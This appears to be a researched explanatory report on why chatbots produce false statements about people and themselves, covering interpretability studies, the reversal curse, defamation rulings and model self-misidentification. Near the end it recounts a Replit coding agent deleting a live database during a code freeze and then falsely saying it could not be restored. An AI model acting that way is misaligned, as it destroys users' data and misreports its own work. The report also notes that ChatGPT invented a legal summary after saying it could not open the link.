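All four families therefore carried some information about which names were real, but in three of them it never led the models to decline. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers without declining once, even when the person did not exist. Gemma 4 did decline, mostly when asked about people. It refused 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal.

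Brzezinka averaged Gemma 4 12B's activations for well-known athletes and for unfamiliar ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "familiarity" direction. Shifting the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards "familiar" cut the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random shifts of the same size damaged the text but produced no refusals.

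This experiment covered one model and 126 athletes, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it. The push also acted on every token of the reply. The experiment shows that a push along this direction can switch refusal on and off, but not whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on the same mechanism.

The two Gemma studies and the Anthropic study support the idea that a model's familiarity with a name is separate from its tendency to decline to answer, and that post-training determines how closely the two are linked. This could explain why some models in Li and Shi's test often declined when they didn't recognise a name, while others always supplied a biography.

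### A correction that comes late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that tip it towards answering or abstaining. Their measure uses the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. They took the highest-scoring token that could begin an ordinary answer and the highest-scoring token that could begin an abstention, and subtracted one from the other:

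margin = (score of the best answering token) − (score of the best abstaining token)

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The researchers recorded a margin of 3.25 for Qwen 3.5 4B on one unanswerable question. Since the difference between two tokens' raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the answering token was about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one (e³·²⁵ ≈ 26).

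The researchers tested ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three collections of questions. The unanswerable questions included some with no definite answer, some about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some that needed a document they had removed. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote.

In every model, the margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the activations carried information about which questions had no answer. The models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

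To find the components responsible, the researchers attached a dial to each attention head and each processing block that follows the heads. They first adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to turn every dial up and, separately, to turn every dial down. A dial that stayed low under upward pressure marked a component that promotes abstention, and one that stayed high under downward pressure marked a component that promotes answering. Most dials followed the pressure. The components whose dials resisted it formed the "commit-abstain circuit", which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

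The components that promote answering tend to come earlier. On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually answered. It then dropped sharply if the model was going to abstain. In cases where the model answered, the push kept growing until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to turn the margin negative.

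The correction is also weak. With the output of the abstaining components doubled or tripled, models answered 20% of unanswerable questions, down from 30%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32% to about 42%. Even after a thousandfold increase, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. By contrast, a tenfold increase in the output of the answering components almost eliminated wrongful abstention.

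One result complicates this account of early pressure to answer and late correction. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answering components, the models answered more often. The method had selected these components because they contributed more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them made the models worse at telling the two apart. The phrase "promotes answering" therefore describes these components only loosely.

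The researchers also trained a small classifier to read the circuit's components separately. It made the right choice between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. The components contain useful information that is partly lost when the model adds their contributions together.

Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that have no answer, or none in the supplied text. Questions about Karpathy's papers or a stranger's birthday do have answers, so the study doesn't cover errors about them. The circuit may play a part in those errors too.

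### What small models can and cannot tell us

Changing a model's activations can make it begin a refusal without completing it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B's activations that made every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse. The rest went back to giving an answer. When Kazei supplied the opening words without changing the activations, about a third of the replies again refused. The direction appears to control how the reply begins, and much of what follows depends on the words already written. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong change to the activations led to a completed refusal 87% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for weaker changes.

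Kazei also found that Qwen3-1.7B declined for a shallow reason. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won best actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony. A researcher who looked only at the refusals could easily have thought the model was responding to missing knowledge rather than to dates.

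Most of this internal evidence comes from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has long since replaced. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated checks on their own knowledge, so the Karpathy misfire could be rarer in current models or work differently.

### Facts stored in one direction

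Whether a model can state a fact also depends on which name the question supplies. In an example from *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it replied that it didn't have that information. Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. In their tests, GPT-4 answered 79% of questions that asked for a celebrity's parent and 33% of those that gave the parent and asked for the celebrity, according to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025).

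Next-token training explains much of the asymmetry. From the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", a model learns to give a higher probability to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is". That sentence doesn't train it to predict "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". A database can look up a family link from either name, but a language model has to learn each direction from text, and few documents name the mother first. Similarly, if every page says "Ilse Varnholt wrote the handbook on Baltic marshes", a model might complete a sentence that begins with her name and still fail when someone asks who wrote the handbook.

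The reversal curse still holds completely when training covers only one direction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports an experiment with randomly matched husbands and wives, and parents and children. A model that learned the pairs in one direction never answered a reverse question correctly. The researchers then added seemingly empty statements to the training data, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Accuracy on the reverse questions rose to nearly 50%, although the model had not seen any pair in reverse.

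Recent commercial models do much better on real facts. Calderon and colleagues tested recall in both directions, using only facts that each model had stored. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when asked directly and 74.0% in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse in reverse. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's, because Berglund and colleagues asked about the parents of celebrities, an unusually hard case, and did not limit their test to stored facts.

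In multiple-choice tests, however, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could pick out the right name when they saw it, so they had stored the link in some form that worked both ways, but they had trouble producing the name themselves.

Claude gave a false answer about Karpathy, a familiar name, while GPT-4 declined to give a true answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, an unfamiliar one. No one traced how GPT-4 produced its reply, so the direction of the question may explain it entirely. But we would expect both kinds of error if a model used the familiarity of a name to determine whether to answer.

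### Guess, confabulation or bullshit

Many writers object to "hallucination" because it suggests a false perception, and a chatbot answering from memory perceives nothing. Researchers haven't settled on a replacement. In a survey cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% preferred "fabrication". Three other proposed terms imply something about what happens inside the model, so evidence from inside the model can help us judge whether they are accurate.

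In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" is the right word for what chatbots write. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who said that a liar tries to hide the truth while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. On their view, a language model is designed to produce text that sounds right, and its true statements come from the same process as its false ones. The word therefore covers everything the model writes, whereas "hallucination" implies that only the errors need explaining. "Bullshit" also implies that someone is responsible. *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post, applies this to AI companies, arguing that people may not be to blame for what they hallucinate but are to blame for bullshit. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, recalls fellow students using the word for essays made of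 guesses, generalities and loosely related facts, arranged to look like an answer, a description that also fits many invented biographies.

"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes how some patients with brain damage unintentionally fill gaps in memory with false accounts of their past. Specialists have called this "honest lying". The word fits a system that lacks a fact, supplies a plausible one and gives no sign of noticing. Critics on the same blog reply that the term makes a product's failure sound innocent, or that people confabulate to make sense of their own past, a need that a model doesn't have. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for confident errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question in their test. They call the rest "semantic illusions", after a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two,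 although they know that the ark was Noah's.

Alexander prefers the word "guesses" to "hallucinations". In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares a model to a pupil who guesses on a multiple-choice test because a blank scores nothing. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay on the cotton gin for a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but a model has no embarrassment, and its training rewards guesses, as does the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Alexander first planned to call the errors lies, because he understood that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates. Friends persuaded him that a model with no better answer is giving its best guess.

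The tracing studies give little support for calling these errors lies. A lie requires the speaker to believe something other than what they say, and the studies found no sign that the models had a correct answer that they did not give. Lindsey and colleagues explain the Karpathy error without deception: the model recognised the name but lacked the fact. Kazei searched Qwen3-1.7B for a feature specific to confabulation and found none, though a larger model could differ. The false answers looked like ordinary attempts to answer with the fact missing.

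Frankfurt's description of bullshit as indifference to truth fits Qwen3, Bielik and PLLuM much better than Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 4. An unfamiliar name makes Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 4 more likely to decline to answer, so they are not wholly indifferent to whether they have the facts. The activations of Qwen3, Bielik and PLLuM distinguish real people from invented ones, but their replies in Brzezinka's test never reflected this.

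"Guess" is a good word for how a model arrives at a particular detail. Pickleball for Michael Batkin, and chess after the researchers interfered, each came from a range of plausible sports. The word fits the Karpathy reply less well, because people who guess normally know that they are guessing. During that reply, features associated with a known answer were active, so the model's internal state was partly like its state when it has the fact.

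That makes "confabulation", in the medical sense, the better word for why the model answered at all. The word can still fit Nguyen and colleagues' models, which answered questions despite carrying signs that they were unanswerable, because such signs are not the same as awareness of an error. As another reader of Alexander's blog points out, brain scans can also show differences between true and false memories that people sincerely report as equally true. On present evidence, then, "guessing" describes how the model produces the detail, and "confabulation" describes why it sounds confident. Neither word suits a chatbot that repeats a misprinted birth year from a conference programme, because it has recalled exactly what it read.

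## Real people described as criminals

When a chatbot wrongly calls someone a criminal, that person can lose work or friends, or be put in danger. Four cases from 2023 and 2024 became widely known. OpenAI and Microsoft have since replaced the models involved, though similar cases have continued into 2026.

| Person and chatbot | Request | Answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor (ChatGPT, 2023) | What part did he play in a bribery scandal? | He took part in the bribery and went to prison. | He exposed it. |
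| Mark Walters, American radio host (ChatGPT, 2023) | Summarise the legal complaint at this web address. | It accuses Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. | The complaint does not mention him. |
| Martin Bernklau, German journalist (Copilot, 2024) | Who is he? | He is a convicted child abuser who escaped from a psychiatric hospital. | He reported on criminal trials. |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, Norwegian private citizen (ChatGPT, 2024) | Who is he? | He murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. | He has three sons, and nobody has accused him of a crime. |

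No one has traced how the models produced any of these answers, so the explanations below are inferences from what the chatbots wrote and what the record shows.

### How the accusations may have arisen

Hood had worked at a banknote printer owned by Australia's central bank and reported bribes to foreign officials. ChatGPT linked him to the right scandal but gave him the wrong role, which makes this a conflation. News reports would have put his name near words such as "bribes", "guilty" and "prison". Most people named in such reports are suspects, so a model that had linked Hood to the scandal without storing his role could easily have given him the most common one. The question also assumed that he had played some part in the scandal.

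Bernklau had covered trials around Tübingen for many years. Microsoft's Copilot searches the web, so its mistake may have come from pages it had just fetched, which carried his byline. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' names, so his may often have been the only full name in the article. Copilot may therefore have attributed the crime to him, which would also be a conflation. One could test this by giving a model the same court reports with and without the byline and comparing its answers.

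Holmen's case looks more like fabrication. ChatGPT wrote that two boys had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim and that a court had sentenced Holmen, their father, to 21 years in prison. It was right that he had three sons and that Trondheim was his home town. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which took up his case, searched newspaper archives for someone he might have been confused with and found no explanation. The correct details may have come from the training data, or some may have been lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Either way, they would make the story more convincing to an acquaintance who recognized them.

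The error about Walters began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to read and summarise an online legal complaint, as Wilson Sonsini (2025), OpenAI's law firm, describes it. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed the lawsuit, and Walters was never a party to it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025). ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, then produced a summary anyway. The summary named Walters as the group's chief financial officer, a post he never held.

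A summary of a complaint normally names a defendant and an accusation, just as Renze's memoir template included an anecdote. With no text to draw on, the model probably filled in both with plausible details. It may have produced Walters's name because he is well known among gun-rights supporters. The lawsuit and the people in the summary were real, but the accusation was false and came from the model.

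### When every sentence is true of someone

Conflation can also join facts about two people with the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave the open model Llama 13B several Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography of Dick Hanley. Each sentence it wrote was true of one of two men with that name, but together the sentences described an Olympic swimmer who was born in 1936 and died at Stanford University Hospital in 1970. The swimmer was born in 1936 but lived until 2022. The man who died at the hospital in 1970 was a football coach.

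Min and colleagues' FActScore would give this biography 100%, because one Wikipedia page confirms the swimmer's birth and another confirms the coach's death.

The same thing could happen to Ilse Varnholt, the invented soil chemist. Suppose a second Ilse Varnholt is a bookkeeper convicted of fraud, and the checker has a page about each woman. A chatbot writes: "Ilse Varnholt is a soil chemist who was born in Kiel and studied in Göttingen. A court in Lübeck convicted her of fraud in 2011, and she spent two years in prison."

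| Atomic fact | Chemist's page | Bookkeeper's page |
|---|---|---|
| She is a soil chemist. | Supports it | Doesn't |
| She was born in Kiel. | Supports it | Doesn't |
| She studied in Göttingen. | Supports it | Doesn't |
| A court convicted her of fraud in 2011. | Doesn't | Supports it |
| She spent two years in prison. | Doesn't | Supports it |

FActScore accepts support from either page, so the text scores five out of five. Chiang and Lee's revised measure, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups, one for each person whom a reader without prior knowledge would think the text describes. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page:

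D-FActScore = (1/|A|) × Σᵢ (number of facts in group Aᵢ that person i's page supports)

Here |A| is the total number of facts. A reader would take the text to be about one woman, so all five facts form one group. The chemist matches that group best, and her page supports three of the facts, so the text scores 60%. If the second sentence had begun "Another Ilse Varnholt, a bookkeeper," there would be two groups, and the text would correctly score 100%.

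To find out how often models mix up people who share a name, Chiang and Lee took 500 such names from Wikipedia. For each name, a search program fetched five passages, which covered an average of 2.2 people with that name. The models then wrote biographies from the passages, and people checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People whose facts appear |
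|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person. Llama almost always wrote what looked like one biography, although it used facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied the passages more faithfully, but lower on D-FActScore because it more often copied from the wrong person's page.

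These models are now old, so the scores don't measure how often current ones make this mistake, but the experiment does show how retrieval can cause it. A search for a name returns pages that contain the name, whoever they are about, and each page retrieved makes its details more likely to appear in the answer. The open models still merged people even though the passages came with titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which should have helped. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did hardly better than the one with 13 billion. Showing the models example biographies that each kept to one of several people with the same name didn't reliably help either.

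The models also had to cite their sources, but here too, checking each sentence separately can miss the error. A reader who clicks the link after "convicted her of fraud" would find a page confirming that an Ilse Varnholt was convicted. To notice the error, the reader would have to check whether the page is about the same woman.

D-FActScore would add little in Hood's case, because "A court convicted Brian Hood" is false and an ordinary fact-by-fact check should reject it if the source says who was guilty. D-FActScore also needs a page about the right person. If only the convicted bookkeeper had a page, a text that described only her crime would score 100%, even if the user had asked about the chemist.

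### Two mix-ups in search summaries

The most recent German case concerns a doctor who was a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague alerted him to what Google's AI Mode, which writes its own answers to searches, produced for his name and the word "Freistellung" (release from duties). Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the answer attributed to him a release from duties, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all involved another former university professor instead.

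The chatbot confused the doctor, who had just left his post, with the other professor. The word "Freistellung" in the query may have led the search to pages about that professor's departure, but no one has tested this.

A Munich publishing house had a similar experience in January 2026. A search for its name and "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unjustified invoices and frequent changes of name. The publisher told the regional court, LG München I (2026), that the overview had mixed in information about unrelated firms. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher to those firms. The first source cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

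A reader who checked the links could have caught this error more easily than the one about Dick Hanley. But many true answers aren't fully supported by their sources, so a reader who rejected every such answer would reject many true ones. According to the security company JetStream's *AI Advisory*, which summarizes tests commissioned by the New York Times, AI Overviews answered 85% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

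### What courts expect of readers

Whether a false answer harms someone's reputation depends partly on whether readers believe it. Judges have reached different conclusions, partly because they had different readers in mind.

In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's lawsuit without sending it to a jury. Judge Tracie Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it can be wrong, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl also admitted he had not believed the output.

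Riehl was a journalist who knew the subject and had seen a warning in the same conversation, which limits how far the finding about readers extends. An employer who looks up a job applicant may be in a very different position.

The court also found that Walters had not proved negligence or any damage, according to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a review of five disputes by the Taiwanese news outlet 報新聞. The review found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticises the court's opinion, although he considers the lawsuit bogus. He reads the opinion as implying that any developer that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with "actual malice". Under American law, public figures must prove actual malice to win a defamation case, which means proving that the defendant knew a statement was false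 or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

In July 2026, a Delaware court let a similar case go forward. Robby Starbuck, a conservative American filmmaker and activist, is suing over 22 answers that Google's AI tools gave between August and October 2025. The answers included claims that he was convicted of assault in 2001, pleaded guilty after a shooting, and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says the tools also invented sources for their claims. Adams (2026) observes in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Google has not argued that any of the answers are true. If Starbuck's account is right, most of these errors are fabrications.

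Google cited Walters's case and its own warnings to users. Judge Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled on evidence, but nobody had yet collected any in Delaware. It was still unclear what warnings users had seen. Delaware law also requires only that a recipient would understand a statement as defamatory, so Starbuck doesn't have to show that anyone believed it. He describes two people who asked him about the accusations, one of whom seemed to believe Starbuck had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

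Another difference is that Starbuck had complained before the answers appeared. He sent two letters to Google's legal department, and Judge Adams accepted that these could help prove actual malice, without knowing what they said. At this stage, Adams had to treat Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether Starbuck could possibly win, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable.

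On 28 May 2026, LG München I held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it evaluated the search results in its own words and contained claims found in none of them. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court took a very different view of readers from the Georgia court. It answered that users had no reason to check, because the overview was complete in itself and contained no sign of unreliability. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

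The different outcomes in Georgia and Munich also reflect what the claimants wanted. Walters sought damages, so he had to prove fault. The publisher asked the court to stop the statements, and German law allows this even if nobody was at fault. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor reported it in June (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026).

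The regional court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026 and issued an interim order for Google to stop showing three versions of the false text about the doctor. It did so partly because the doctor had told Google about the mistake twice and Google had declined to act.

Two other German rulings show the limits of this approach. In Berlin, a perfume maker objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its brands. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court saw the answers as a search format because they stayed close to the linked results, and that it found no trademark use by Google. In Frankfurt, surgeons lost a case over a medical summary because the judges found it "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*.

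All these judges were applying legal standards about a hypothetical reader. Their rulings are poor evidence of how often actual readers believe a chatbot.

In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority over ChatGPT's false story about Holmen. It said OpenAI had broken the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. On this argument, the story breaks the law even if every reader doubts it, and a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes is no excuse. The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. The Munich case didn't test noyb's argument, because the regulation protects people and the claimants were companies.

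### Attempts to remove a false accusation

Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct its answers. He dropped the planned lawsuit by February 2024, mainly because of the cost. By then, a newer version of ChatGPT described him differently, while an older one displayed an error message when users asked about him, according to 報新聞.

One possible remedy for this kind of error is a name filter, a separate program that stops a reply when a listed name appears. In late 2024, users found several names that made ChatGPT stop mid-reply, including those of Hood and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. Another was David Mayer, a name shared by many people. OpenAI unblocked that name and said a tool had flagged it by mistake.

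A filter can stop an accusation quickly, but it also blocks true statements, such as that Hood exposed the bribery, and affects everyone else with the same name. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a question that describes the person without naming them might still produce the false story. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to make a chatbot stop mid-answer when it summarises that page.

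People can also ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's answers. They have to prove their identity and explain what is wrong, and OpenAI decides case by case. A successful request doesn't affect other chatbots or the pages they search.

Web search helped Holmen, because by the time noyb complained, ChatGPT looked people up online and no longer called him a murderer. The group objected that the false information might remain in the model. Search also depends on what the web contains, so it may make things worse for people who share a name with someone notorious.

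Court orders have to deal with answers that keep changing. LG Berlin II (2026), the court in the perfume case, noted that Google's tools write a new text for each query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an answer. In Aachen, similar accusations reappeared when the doctor used different search terms. The Munich publisher found much the same claims in a new overview a week after its lawyers complained. SKW Schwarz explains that this is why the Munich court did not think it was enough for Google to switch off one answer.

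Some later overviews of the publisher included a warning not to confuse it with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. The warning is close to what D-FActScore rewards, because it makes clear that there are two firms. But it still puts the publisher's name next to the word "dubious", and it works only after someone has noticed the mix-up.

A company could also check an answer when someone complains. The Aachen court thought this would have been easy, because Google's AI would have identified the statements as false if Google had shown it the doctor's objections. Monperrus's test offers some support for this, since a model that could not write his biography correctly could still find most of the errors in a text when he listed them. But a model might also accept an objection from someone who really had committed the crime, so the company would have to compare the claim with reliable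 sources. LG München I considered this feasible, since Google has the pages each overview is based on.

People falsely described in this way often have nobody to sue except the AI's provider. The Munich court pointed out that they can't sue the websites a mistaken overview draws on, because those websites never made the false statement.

Compensation has been rare too. None of the five disputes that 報新聞 reviewed had led to a damages award by mid-November 2026. Starbuck settled an earlier case against Meta in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum and became an adviser to the company on political bias and hallucination. The solar company Wolf River Electric claims it lost $24.7 million in 2024 because an AI Overview included a false statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it. A federal court sent that case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether the overview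 was defamatory.

All of these remedies depend on the person finding out about the accusation. The doctor learned of it only because a colleague happened to search for him, and he could not tell who else had read it. Starbuck says Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, but that number comes from the AI's own output. Google objected that he was asking the court to distrust the chatbot's statements about his life but trust its statement about how many people had received them. Adams answered that the figure was at least possible and left its accuracy to be decided on the evidence.

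## Chatbots that misstate who made them and what they did

The user count that Starbuck cited was a chatbot's statement about its own conduct. People often ask a chatbot which company made it, which version is running, whether it finished a job, or why it gave a wrong answer. The model writes its reply the way it writes a biography, by predicting likely words, and it can draw on four main sources.

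| Source | What it can supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | General facts about chatbots, mostly older ones | Nearly everything written about this model |
| Post-training | A name, a maker and a manner of speaking | Where and how a company is running the model |
| The operator's hidden instructions | A role, the date, a list of tools | Whatever the operator didn't include |
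| The visible conversation and tool logs | What the user wrote and what the tools returned | Other conversations, and anything too old to fit |

The operator is whoever runs the model in a product. The operator's hidden instructions, called a system prompt, come before the user's first message. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so during a long job it may lose access to the earliest text.

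Unless someone supplies the information, a model has no access to much of what people ask it about, including its exact version, its settings, its conversations with other people and its operator's decisions. Google's AI would have needed a usage record to count the people who received its answers about Starbuck.

### A DeepSeek model that called itself ChatGPT

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, which often introduced itself as ChatGPT. It also did so in TechCrunch's tests, according to EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*. When pressed, it said it was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. When asked how programmers could connect to DeepSeek's service, it gave instructions for OpenAI's. On 27 December, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times what model it was. Neowin reports that it claimed to be ChatGPT five times and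 DeepSeek three times.

The three correct answers suggest that V3 had learned its own name, but not firmly enough. It lacked stronger post-training on its identity, or a system prompt that stated it. Without either, it probably drew on training text by and about ChatGPT, then the best-known assistant. DeepSeek's statement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, supports this. The company said it had trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

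DeepSeek had a reason to prefer this explanation, because OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected it of deliberately training R1, its next model, on OpenAI's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Either route would put ChatGPT's name into the training data, so the wrong name alone can't show which one DeepSeek took.

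The problem persisted in later versions. A March 2026 survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found a false identity in 16% of replies from V3 and 77% from the newer V3.2 Speciale.

### How often models give the wrong name

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, and seven misidentified themselves. Because these models' writing differed statistically from one another's, the researchers concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying. Their comparison can show that two products don't run the same model, but it can't rule out that one of them trained on some of the other's answers. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had previously appeared to accept OpenAI as its maker, but in the test it answered every such question with the same correct statement,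 so developers can fix this error.

A much larger survey from August 2026, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, asked 190 models eight short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, five times each. The models had no system prompt to tell them their names. Some services secretly add one, so the survey excluded any service that counted suspiciously many tokens for the message "hi".

About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though one wrong answer in 320 was enough to count. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, while the overall rate was about 8%, so a minority of models made most of the errors. Commercial chatbots should make this error less often, because their system prompts usually include their names.

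Wrong names were least common when the question was in English and most common when it was in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them only in Chinese. The survey's explanation is that a model picks up cues from the context about which assistant is likely to be writing, and an assistant writing in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek.

A model that gives many different wrong names is probably guessing, while one that repeats the same wrong name has learned it from somewhere. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, and its answers included more than a dozen identities. When three Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot gave a wrong name, that name was Claude 95–100% of the time.

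Kimi K3, a newer model, has also introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* links this to Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained on millions of exchanges with Claude, a practice called distillation. When researchers supplied the start of K3's reply, the model completed it with dated labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never use for themselves. These labels are consistent with distillation, but they also appear on public web pages. Distillation is a poor explanation for Claude's occasional claims to be DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen.

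Indirect questions can greatly raise the error rate. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models disguised questions, such as what a museum label about the model would say. The models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations.

A model has more trouble naming its version than its maker, because a company may run several similar models at once. In January 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, selected Claude Opus 4.5, but the model said it was Claude Sonnet 4. The user asked in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026) whether the tool had secretly switched models. The answer may have been accurate, or the model may have repeated the name of an older model from its training data. Only the service's records would show which model had replied.

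### Deleted data that came back

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent, a model that can take actions such as editing files and running commands, from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to his posts quoted by LatestLY, the agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

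The agent could have corrected its error by checking Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes a passage from it saying that a rollback included "any database changes". Replit did not automatically separate the development environment from live databases until after the incident, so the passage's reference to the "development environment" does not necessarily exclude a live database.

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. In either case, it answered without the relevant documentation or the result of a rollback. It probably relied on general text about deleted databases, which is often written by people who had no usable backup. This is an inference, because nobody traced how the model produced the answer.

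Training an agent on the documentation would help only until the product changed. Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, gives a different recovery method for each kind of database. An agent that had memorised the 2025 instructions could now mislead a user.

### Grok's reasons for its own suspension

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly from an account on the social network X. In August 2025, X briefly suspended the account. When it returned, people asked Grok what had happened, and NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* and BOOM collected its replies.

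| Grok's explanation | Reported by |
|---|---|
| It had said that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. | NDTV |
| It had broken the rule on hateful conduct with replies that people saw as antisemitic. | NDTV |
| It had quoted American homicide statistics by race, and many users reported it (in French). | BOOM |
| The cause was bugs or mass reports (in Portuguese). | BOOM |
| There had been no suspension, and the screenshot was fake. | NDTV |

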